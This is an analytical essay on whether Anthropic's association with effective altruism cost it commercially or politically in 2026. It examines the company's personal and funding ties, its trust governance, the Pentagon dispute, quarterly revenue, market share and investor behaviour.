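# Did its association with effective altruism cost Anthropic commercially or politically?

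## How is Anthropic tied to effective altruism, and what would count as a cost?

Anthropic is a San Francisco AI developer that makes the Claude models. Its founders were early employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that they left in late 2020, in part because they thought OpenAI under its chief executive, Sam Altman, was putting products ahead of safety research. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and his sister Daniela is its president. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). In November 2026, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according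 to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. People link Anthropic to it more often than they do any other leading AI developer, and in 2026 the link became a political issue. Trump administration officials attacked the movement by name, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War) blacklisted the company. Anthropic still ended the year with the largest stock market debut on record, but that doesn't show that the link did no harm.

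### How the name became a liability

Effective altruism goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the idea as treating charity like a math problem, by working out which causes save the most lives per dollar and funding those. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, speaks of combining "compassion and care with evidence and reason". Shultz (2026) quotes this definition in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* before criticizing the movement.

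Malaria nets are the classic purchase, but the same arithmetic can also favor spending on AI safety. If you think that advanced AI has even a modest chance of killing everyone, and that hardly anybody is working on the problem, then slightly reducing that chance looks like a better use of money than almost anything else. Part of the movement reasoned this way, and many of its members went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. People who dislike the belief that advanced AI may destroy humanity call it "AI doomerism", and they tend to see it as centered in EA.

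Two scandals caused most of the damage to effective altruism's reputation. One was the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that owned a stake in Anthropic. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the movement's best-known advocates and biggest funders. He had promised to get rich in order to give the money away, but he took his customers' deposits and was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. Pollard (2026) writes in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the movement's reputation "took a hit", which understates the damage. Critics saw Bankman-Fried as an example of what happens when people let good ends excuse the means. Charities that had counted on FTX grants lost them, and some had to give back money they had already received.

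The other scandal was at OpenAI, where the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been candid with it. Two of the directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA, while Adam D'Angelo, who voted the same way, had no known ties. Much of Silicon Valley concluded that the movement had nearly wrecked one of the world's most valuable startups over its fears about AI, and that view persisted even though it was at best incomplete.

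For Anthropic, the OpenAI affair is arguably more awkward than the FTX fraud. The fraud made EA look disreputable, but nobody has to fear that an AI developer will steal deposits. From the OpenAI affair, investors and customers could conclude that people with EA convictions might sacrifice a company if they controlled it. And Anthropic has deliberately given outsiders power over its board.

### People, money and ideas

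Anthropic's personal ties to effective altruism are the closest and the easiest to document. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, co-founded GiveWell, which ranks charities by their results, and Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders. He and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and he and Daniela lived with Dario while they were engaged. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's protocols for managing the risks of powerful models. Anthropic did not announce the hire; Mathews and Goldman learned of it from a change to his LinkedIn page.

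Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the constitution that guides Claude, was formerly married to MacAskill. She, Dario Amodei and the co-founder Jack Clark have all signed the Giving What We Can pledge, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an early 2026 article in Transformer. Transformer is an AI news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It also cites a 2019 blog post in which Ben Mann explained why he identified as an effective altruist. Transformer calls Mann a co-founder, but he is not among the seven Sataua names.

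How far these ties extend below Anthropic's leadership is much less clear. Transformer found nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But they were a small share of Anthropic's staff. The company had 5,300 employees by November 2026, and even if it had half that many at the time of the conference, the 30 were about 1% of them. Many people sympathize with a movement without attending its conferences, so the figure is a minimum, but it is weak evidence that EA views are widespread at the company.

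Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a group of outsiders with no financial stake, who choose a share of the company's directors that rises over time to a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents it as a safeguard for extreme events, when shareholders' interests might diverge from everyone else's. At least three of the five initial trustees came from EA or organizations close to it. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, the legal home of several EA organizations, and later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell. Kanika Bahl's charity, Evidence Action, had long received GiveWell's support.

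By the summer of 2026, Shah was the only one of the earlier trustees still serving. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano left the following April for a government post. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Robinson and Bahl had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, was joining. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined next, and Anthropic then listed the trustees as Bernanke, Shah, Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine. Anthropic says Cuéllar has since moved to a job inside the company. Kahn reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) that Stubbs joined in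 October.

Replacing the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism with a judge and a central banker looks like an effort by Anthropic to distance itself from EA. That may be the only motive, or Anthropic may have wanted more prominent people, as any company does when it gets very large. Anthropic has not given distance from EA as a reason.

The trust's power has limits as well. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, the trust can elect a majority of the board, but a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing line by line in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, and that the trust looks like a body for good governance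 rather than AI safety. If so, EA never had much formal power to steer Anthropic, and it now has less.

Money has flowed in both directions between Anthropic and effective altruism. Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on extinction risks, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are behind Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the EA community itself. In 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times.

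Anthropic's founders and staff are now due to give away far larger sums. The seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, together worth $112 billion at the IPO price, or roughly fourteen times everything Coefficient Giving has directed. About half the staff take part in a program to donate shares, which Anthropic matches at up to three for one. EA organizations expect to benefit. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, citing the much greater funding it thinks is on the way.

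The founders' pledges to give away their fortunes may not be a tie to EA. Effective altruists make such pledges, but rich people did so long before the movement began in 2009. Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and nobody has settled who will receive the money. Amodei's published reason for the pledge was the danger of wealth concentrating in too few hands, a common argument among social democrats too. The first gifts from the company's recent $50 million commitment to Bay Area nonprofits went to a food bank and a firefighters' toy program, among others. An effective altruist comparing charities by impact would be unlikely to choose the toy program. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, at least one co-founder is about to donate to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings program for children.

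The remaining tie is that Anthropic's ideas resemble EA's. Kaplan, the chief science officer, recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car ride discussing how one might investigate which charitable causes do the most good, which is almost word for word the founding question of EA. Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and its safety policies are based on the idea that the technology could go catastrophically wrong.

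But the intellectual tie is the hardest to attribute to EA in particular, because the central belief has spread widely. In September 2026 Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slowing AI development, and Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. People who share the belief also disagree about Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

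### Four things that critics run together

Political attacks on Anthropic can mix objections to effective altruism with other complaints about the company. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026, written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser set out the Amodeis' connections to EA, including Daniela's marriage, blamed the movement for building an "AI-doom pipeline", accused it of ranking shrimp above families, and mentioned Bankman-Fried. Sources around the administration added complaints that were not about EA, for instance that Anthropic employs too many Biden-era liberals.

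The EA label is the public description of Anthropic or its leaders as effective altruists. It can persist whether or not they accept it, and the Amodeis do not.

A safety reputation means being known for taking the dangers of AI seriously, which is different from being associated with effective altruism. Hassabis has one, and hardly anybody calls him an effective altruist. A company could acquire one even if none of its employees had heard of Giving What We Can.

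Conduct means what Anthropic has done. The most consequential example is the two usage limits it insisted on in contracts with military customers: no mass domestic surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. Conduct also includes lobbying, such as the $40 million the company gave in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and Amodei's public warnings, which he chose to make.

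A partisan image is the impression that Anthropic is a company of Democrats. It overlaps with the effective altruism label more than the others do, because about 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey of effective altruists leaned left. But a technology company in San Francisco can get a reputation for liberalism without any ties to effective altruism.

A complaint by Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, shows why these distinctions matter. He said that effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" had served to "strong arm" the US military. The complaint names EA, but it seems to be about contract terms. Suppose Anthropic had kept all its EA ties but signed whatever the Pentagon offered, and suppose a company without those ties had insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic. If Hegseth would have objected only in the second case, then the limits caused the harm and the EA label was just an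 insult.

A reasonable objection to this sorting is that the founders' EA convictions may be the reason for the safety policies, and therefore for the usage limits, which would make EA ultimately responsible for the limits' effects. This may well be right, at least in part, but it changes the question to what Anthropic would be like had its founders never met these ideas. It would be a different company, and quite possibly would not exist, given why they left OpenAI. The effect of the label is the difference it would have made if the same people had built the same products, with the same policies and contract terms, but without the public description. This is also the comparison that another AI developer can use, since it can choose how openly to associate with a movement.

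### What a cost is

A cost is the difference between what happened to Anthropic and what would have happened without the effective altruism label. No one can observe that counterfactual, so a good year for the company is only weak evidence that the label did no harm.

Imagine a software company that sells $100 million of its product in one year and $1 billion three years later. Sales have grown tenfold. The founders are on magazine covers. Now suppose that some awkward label hangs over the company, and that without it sales would have grown elevenfold, to $1.1 billion. The label costs the company $100 million a year, about 9% of what it could have sold, and no line in the accounts will show it. The customers who stayed away do not send a note. (The mistake works in the other direction too. Had sales halved, that would not prove that the label did it.)

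The $100 million is a net cost, so it could combine a larger loss with a gain. For example, wary customers could have withheld $150 million in orders because of the label, which would be the gross cost. If the label also attracted gifted engineers who wanted to work with like-minded people, and their work brought in $50 million that the company would otherwise have missed, the net cost would be $100 million. Had the engineers brought in $200 million instead, the label would have produced a net gain of $50 million, despite the same $150 million in lost orders. Estimating the net effect therefore requires evidence about both the lost customers and the engineers, since interviews with only one group would show only the cost or only the benefit.

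Anthropic's possible losses are even harder to add up, because some have no price. An official's refusal to meet might matter more than a lost contract, or not at all. Combining such losses with lost revenue in a single figure would give false precision, so the two have to be considered separately.

We can't observe how Anthropic would have fared without the association, so all the evidence about its effect is indirect. The plainest evidence is the reasons people give for their decisions. An official or a customer who says "we dropped them because of effective altruism" has told us something, but people tailor their reasons to their audience. The White House memo was written to persuade, with Trump in mind and during a midterm campaign, so its author had a strong incentive to choose whatever sounded worst. Sometimes the stated reason fits none of the categories. When people at Anthropic asked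 about a meeting between Amodei and the president, White House officials advised against it because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird". That could refer to effective altruism, the safety warnings, or just his manner.

Companies' own risk disclosures have a different weakness, because lawyers list nearly everything that could go wrong, since a company can be sued for leaving something out. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the risks Anthropic described to investors include human extinction, the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. An entry on such a list is good evidence that somebody thought a loss possible, but almost no evidence that one occurred.

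Timing can help more. Anthropic's ties to EA include friendships that began well before the company existed and money from the movement at its founding. Because these ties have been constant for years, they are a poor explanation for trouble that begins in a particular month. If the trouble starts just after a contract dispute, the dispute is the more likely cause. The EA label could still have made the dispute worse, and timing alone cannot rule that out. Some coincidences are also uninformative. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic's shares fell 1.4% while the Nasdaq rose roughly 6%, on the news that Jensen Huang was returning as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. There is little reason to attribute that gap to effective altruism.

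Comparing Anthropic with similar companies can also help, especially OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have issued safety warnings and hired effective altruists but are much less often labelled effective altruist. If they suffered the same setbacks as Anthropic, the label probably was not the cause, but if they did not, it might have been. There are only a handful of such companies, and they differ in their products, their customers and their executives' friendships, so the comparison is more useful for ruling out bad explanations than for measuring the label's effect.

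Finally, one can compare forecasts with outcomes, though this is less rigorous than it looks. Anyone forecasting Anthropic's sales or share price in 2026 already knew about the EA connection and had presumably allowed for it, so beating the forecast shows only that the label did no more harm than people expected. The result also depends heavily on which forecast one picks. In late October Sataua reported that the IPO might raise as much as $100 billion and value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The IPO fell slightly short of those expectations, raising $81.3 billion at the very bottom of the valuation range. Three weeks after that report, however, Anthropic was marketing the shares at $70 to $78, and it sold them at $83, a strong result compared with what its own bankers had expected.

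## Did Anthropic's sales suffer?

Anthropic sold about twelve times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier. If its association with effective altruism put customers off, that increase hides the lost sales. But growth slowed sharply during the quarter, as one would expect if customers were staying away, so the causes of the slowdown matter.

### Revenue and profit by quarter

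Anthropic's revenue for the three months to September 30, 2026 was $16,956 million, up from $1,382 million a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The S-1 that Anthropic filed in October had full accounts only up to June, but the company added the third quarter a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

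| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | about $0.38 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | about 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.04 billion | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 come from subtraction. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives revenue of $2.545 billion for the first nine months and $4.585 billion for the full year, which leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. Fortune (2026) gives $787 million for the second quarter. Subtracting that and third-quarter revenue from the nine-month total leaves about $376 million for the first quarter.

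The 2026 figures can be checked against the growth rates. Dividing $16.96 billion by 1.47 gives about $11.5 billion for the second quarter, and dividing that by 2.44 gives about $4.7 billion for the first. The exact figures for the two quarters add up to $16.286 billion, the total Anthropic reported for the half-year.

Sales growth of 47% in the third quarter was almost the same as the rate at the end of 2025, while the second quarter's 144% was the exception. Had Anthropic kept growing at 144%, it would have sold $28 billion in the third quarter and $69 billion in the fourth. Still, the company's size doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because sales also grew by fewer dollars in the third quarter ($5.4 billion) than in the second ($6.8 billion).

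The timing of the slowdown doesn't fit the EA label well as a cause. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, and sales grew faster in the next full quarter than in any other in the table. The White House memo that attacked the movement circulated in September, when the slow quarter was nearly over. Big companies take months to change suppliers, so some customers alarmed in the spring may not have left until the summer. But Anthropic's customers can cut back more easily than most, by using Claude less. About 80% of first-half revenue came from charges for usage, and much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

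Profits have been less steady than sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, as operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power that it had rented under short-term deals, which cost it much more than its multi-year contracts. (The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge, which arose because the company's convertible notes had gone up in value.)

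Anthropic also attributed its operating loss to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion for the quarter. They are the item in its accounts most closely connected to effective altruism, since a company whose founders had no ties to the movement might well have matched donations less generously. But the charges result from the matching policy rather than from Anthropic's public association with effective altruism, and they don't reflect lost customers.

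### Anthropic beside OpenAI

OpenAI sells much the same products without the EA label, though its public figures are less complete than Anthropic's. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that leaked audited accounts put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

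In 2025, OpenAI's sales were nearly three times Anthropic's. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was selling about 70% more than OpenAI. Compared with their average quarters in 2025, OpenAI's sales had roughly tripled, while Anthropic's had grown almost fifteenfold. Anthropic probably overtook OpenAI around the summer. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put Anthropic ahead by mid-August on run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The two companies may count sales through cloud partners differently, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but no plausible accounting difference could explain the whole gap in growth.

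Anthropic, which carried the EA label, gained ground on OpenAI, which didn't. This is decent evidence that the label didn't greatly reduce Anthropic's sales, but much weaker evidence against a moderate effect, since the two companies differ in plenty of other ways. For example, Anthropic had a head start in coding agents, programs that write and test software largely on their own, because it launched Claude Code in February 2025, two months before OpenAI's first competing tool. Strong demand for that product could have hidden a good deal of reluctance to buy from Anthropic.

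### Market share

Revenue totals mix businesses with individual subscribers, so enterprise market share is also useful. Two common measures of it are each supplier's estimated share of business spending on AI and the number of businesses that pay each supplier anything.

Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, tracks AI adoption among more than 85,000 US businesses. Its index counts a business as an adopter if it makes at least one payment during the month, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. In January 2026, just before the Pentagon dispute became public, 19.5% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 35.9% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). Anthropic took the lead in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%. By August it led by 43.8% to 39.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

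The share of businesses paying Anthropic more than doubled in the seven months when the company's politics were most in the news. Some of the new customers may even have liked what they read about its stand on safety, but payment records don't show why they paid.

Ramp's figures have other limits. They record which suppliers a company pays but not how much, as The Decoder points out, and the sample consists of Ramp's own customers, who are mostly American. A business that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud may show up only as a customer of Amazon. About 56% of the businesses in the sample paid for some AI product in September, far less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's August shares added together, so roughly half of the buyers must have been paying both. A company uneasy about Anthropic could move most of its work to OpenAI, keep a small Anthropic subscription, and still count as a customer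 of both.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates spending instead. It surveys people who make decisions about AI at US companies and combines their answers with its own model of the market. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what enterprises spent on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares predate the Pentagon dispute. The latest edition, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, put business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times the whole market a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times that of the same months in 2025. The two figures don't cover quite the same things, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Anthropic's share of the market grew.

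Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its website congratulated the company on its IPO "from your partners at Menlo Ventures". Surveys like this depend on what respondents report and how analysts fill the gaps, so the results can favor a company without anyone cheating. a16z, a venture firm with a stake in OpenAI, published a survey at about the same time as Menlo's 2025 figures that gave OpenAI about 56% of enterprise spending. Each investor found its own company in front, which may not be a coincidence. But a16z also found that Anthropic had gained more ground since May 2025 than any other leading developer, and that 44% of enterprises were already using its models in production. Since investors in both companies found that Anthropic was gaining, the trend is probably real, even though its exact share is uncertain.

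### Why growth slowed

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, mostly because of its products. Users disliked several versions of Opus, the company's main line of large models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Fable, a newer and more expensive Anthropic model, came with terms about keeping customers' data that put off some buyers, which Anthropic discusses in the S-1. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that the third quarter is a slow season.

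Ramp's economists put more weight on prices. The typical price of a million tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge by, had dropped 41% from its peak in March. Businesses were using more AI but choosing cheaper models, and some had set company-wide defaults to steer staff away from the most expensive ones. Ramp also blamed "mediocre adoption of Fable 5". Among the 1% of firms that spend the most, median spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 a month to $7,205. Ramp acknowledges that some of this drop came from engineers going on holiday, and notes similar dips around November and December.

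Anthropic's price cuts appear to have had only a small direct effect on growth. The company told investors that lower prices and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises growth from 47% to 52%, still far below 144%. The shift to cheaper models presumably had a larger effect, but the $600 million doesn't include it if customers simply chose a lower-priced model.

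A shortage of computing power may also have limited Anthropic's sales. Anthropic says it has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would sell it, and short-term rentals made up about half of its compute bill in the third quarter. If Anthropic couldn't serve everyone who wanted to buy, losing a customer over the EA label wouldn't have reduced sales as long as another customer was waiting for the same capacity. But a shortage is unlikely to fully explain the third quarter. Businesses that set defaults to avoid expensive models were choosing to spend less, and more capacity wouldn't have changed that.

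It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. Mowshowitz's account implies that Anthropic fell behind its rivals, while Ramp's implies that the whole market cooled, and Anthropic gained slightly more new paying customers than OpenAI in August. Both accounts can be true, since a company can add customers while existing ones move their heaviest work elsewhere. The slowdown also seems to have continued into the autumn. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, but on Sacra's estimates Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, or 23% in three months. Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by Ramp's customers grew only 1.65% in October.

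None of these explanations of the slowdown involves effective altruism. Mowshowitz's silence on EA is the most telling, because he writes about the dangers of AI for a living and had every reason to mention it if he thought it was hurting sales. The slowdown was also no surprise, so it doesn't need a hidden cause. As early as May, the month after Anthropic first took the lead in Ramp's index, VentureBeat reported that rising costs, limited computing power and pricing by the token threatened that lead.

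Safety comes up only indirectly, and any revenue lost because of it would result from Anthropic's conduct rather than its association with effective altruism. If Anthropic keeps Fable users' data to catch misuse, the sales it lost over those terms are a cost of its safety policies. Enforcing its rules may be another. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, or around $2 billion, and it gives up some of that money whenever it cuts them off.

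### Customers who left

Sacra gives one example of a customer that moved away. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, shifted much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic released Claude for Legal and became its competitor. Reluctance to pay a competitor seems enough to explain the move. Sacra, Ramp and Nolan name no customer that left Anthropic, or refused to sign up, because of effective altruism. The S-1 warns that customers might delay or forgo purchases, but it attributes that risk to the fight with the Pentagon.

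This silence is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the analysts were explaining totals and did not interview the buyers who had turned Anthropic down. A purchasing manager who distrusts effective altruists also has no reason to say so, since they can say they preferred the other product without offending anyone.

Anthropic's net revenue retention is more informative about existing customers. It compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, normally counting those who left as zero. Anthropic's was about 900%, meaning that last year's customers together now spend about nine times as much, so any spending lost through departures was small compared with the growth among those who stayed. But the measure excludes companies that never became customers, which a bad reputation would be most likely to affect.

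A large loss could go unnoticed in these figures. If the label had cost Anthropic 2% of its sales in the third quarter and nothing before, the loss would have been about $350 million, and growth without the label would have been 50% instead of 47%. Nobody could detect that difference when growth has varied between 47% and 144% within a year. Even if the loss had been 10%, or $1.9 billion in one quarter, growth without the label would have been 63%, still within that range.

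A much bigger loss is hard to believe. If the label had cost Anthropic a third of its sales, then without it the company would have sold about $25 billion in the quarter, two and a half times as much as OpenAI. It would have had to do this while many users found its models disappointing, customers were switching to cheaper ones, and it was already struggling to rent computers.

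## Did investors or business partners stay away?

Investors could have avoided Anthropic even while customers didn't. Investors have more reason to care about who controls the company and which officials may turn against it, because they are paying for profits many years ahead, while customers need software that works now.

### The valuation from 2021 to 2026

Anthropic's early funding came largely from effective altruists and people close to them. Tallinn led the opening round of $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In April 2022 Anthropic announced another $580 million, of which FTX had put up $500 million. ChatGPT didn't exist yet and Anthropic had no product on sale, so ordinary venture capitalists may well not have funded the same research on the same terms. The ties to EA were worth a lot to the company at this stage, though the EA label probably wasn't, since these backers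 moved in the same circles as the founders and didn't need a public description.

The values below include the new money raised in each round. The table leaves out separate investments by Amazon and Google.

| Date | Raised | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | not announced |
| April 2022 | $580 million | not announced |
| May 2023 | $450 million | about $4.1 billion |
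| Early 2024 | $750 million | about $18.4 billion |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 (IPO) | $81.3 billion | about $1.5 trillion |

Bigger and more conventional investors took over as Anthropic's funders soon after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Google invested about $300 million within months, and Amazon committed up to $4 billion in September 2023. By early 2024 investors valued Anthropic at more than four times what they had in May 2023, even though OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in between. Investors were putting money into every serious AI developer at the time, so the increase doesn't mean that they approved of EA. But FTX's collapse and Altman's dismissal, the two scandals that most damaged EA's reputation, didn't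 stop Anthropic from raising money.

### What buyers paid for FTX's shares

FTX's bankruptcy provides a cleaner test. Its estate had to sell a large block of Anthropic shares in the same months that Anthropic was selling shares to other investors, so the prices can be compared.

According to bankruptcy filings, the FTX estate agreed in March 2024 to sell about two-thirds of its Anthropic stake for $884 million, and it sold the rest a few months later for $452 million, both at $30 a share. The largest buyer was a company tied to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, which took about $500 million of the first lot. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, also bought shares, as did Fidelity funds and the Ford Foundation. The investment firm G Squared was the biggest buyer of the second lot.

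At the start of 2024 the estate owned 7.84% of Anthropic, which would have been worth $1.44 billion at a valuation of $18.4 billion. The estate received $1.34 billion, about 7% less. Several ordinary factors could explain the gap. The shares carried no votes, the block was unusually large, and the new shares Anthropic was issuing would have reduced the estate's percentage. Anthropic had also ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, which removed some of the richest potential bidders. The seller's disgrace therefore lowered the price little, if at all.

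The timing makes this more informative, because anyone inclined to avoid effective altruism had recent reasons to do so. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman only four months before the first sale, and a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried that same March.

However, this test compares Anthropic shares with other Anthropic shares, so it can only show whether buyers marked down FTX's shares in particular. If investors had marked down the whole company because of its EA ties, the $18.4 billion would already have reflected that, and the two prices would still have matched.

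(The sale looks terrible in hindsight. Even if later share issues had halved the stake, it would have been worth more than $50 billion at the IPO price. But everyone else who sold Anthropic shares in 2024 made the same mistake, and most of them were not in disgrace.)

### Investors during the Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, weeks after investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply chain risk. This formal finding that a supplier endangers national security shuts its products out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them. Hegseth's post also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia does business with the military and also sells chips that Anthropic can't survive without. Taken literally, Hegseth's order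 would have ended those sales. By then, more than 200 investors had put over $60 billion into Anthropic, half of it in the previous month.

Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six people who had invested in Anthropic, and they disagreed about what it should do. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the two usage limits but disliked seeing national security matters aired in public, and said America's adversaries accept far fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to be a net gain for Anthropic, and thought Amodei had done the right thing either way. One of the six had recently sold their entire stake, for reasons Mathews doesn't give.

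The critics in these interviews complained about contract terms and how publicly Amodei fought over them, and none brought up effective altruism. Mathews mentions it as a possible reason for loyalty, noting that many early investors have EA ties and that the company has a strong investor base in Europe, where people have less sympathy for the Pentagon. If that is right, the association may have given Anthropic more patient shareholders than it would otherwise have had. But six people out of several hundred are too few to settle the matter, and those who talk to reporters rarely have the most money at stake.

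The biggest backers mostly kept quiet. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when it came up in a meeting with Hegseth. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the administration further. Another said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, so silence was not always a sign of disapproval. Mathews reports that two large investors, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted others to look for a settlement.

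Investors then put in another $65 billion, in a round led by Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia that Anthropic (2026) announced on May 28. That was about as much as the company had raised in total before the dispute. The round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, two and a half times its February valuation. OpenAI, a rival without the EA label, had been valued at $852 billion in its March fundraising, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

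Some of that money came from companies that may profit from Anthropic's spending. Cloud companies had committed $15 billion of it earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon (Quartz, 2026). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make the memory chips that AI computers need, also invested. A supplier that invests in a big customer may get its money back through orders, so it can tolerate more political risk than a pension fund would. But close to $50 billion remains, much of it from investors with nothing to sell to Anthropic.

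### Refusals

Many investors must have turned Anthropic down over five years, but hardly any have publicly explained why. Like customers, they have little to gain from giving their reasons, especially if they may want to invest in a later round.

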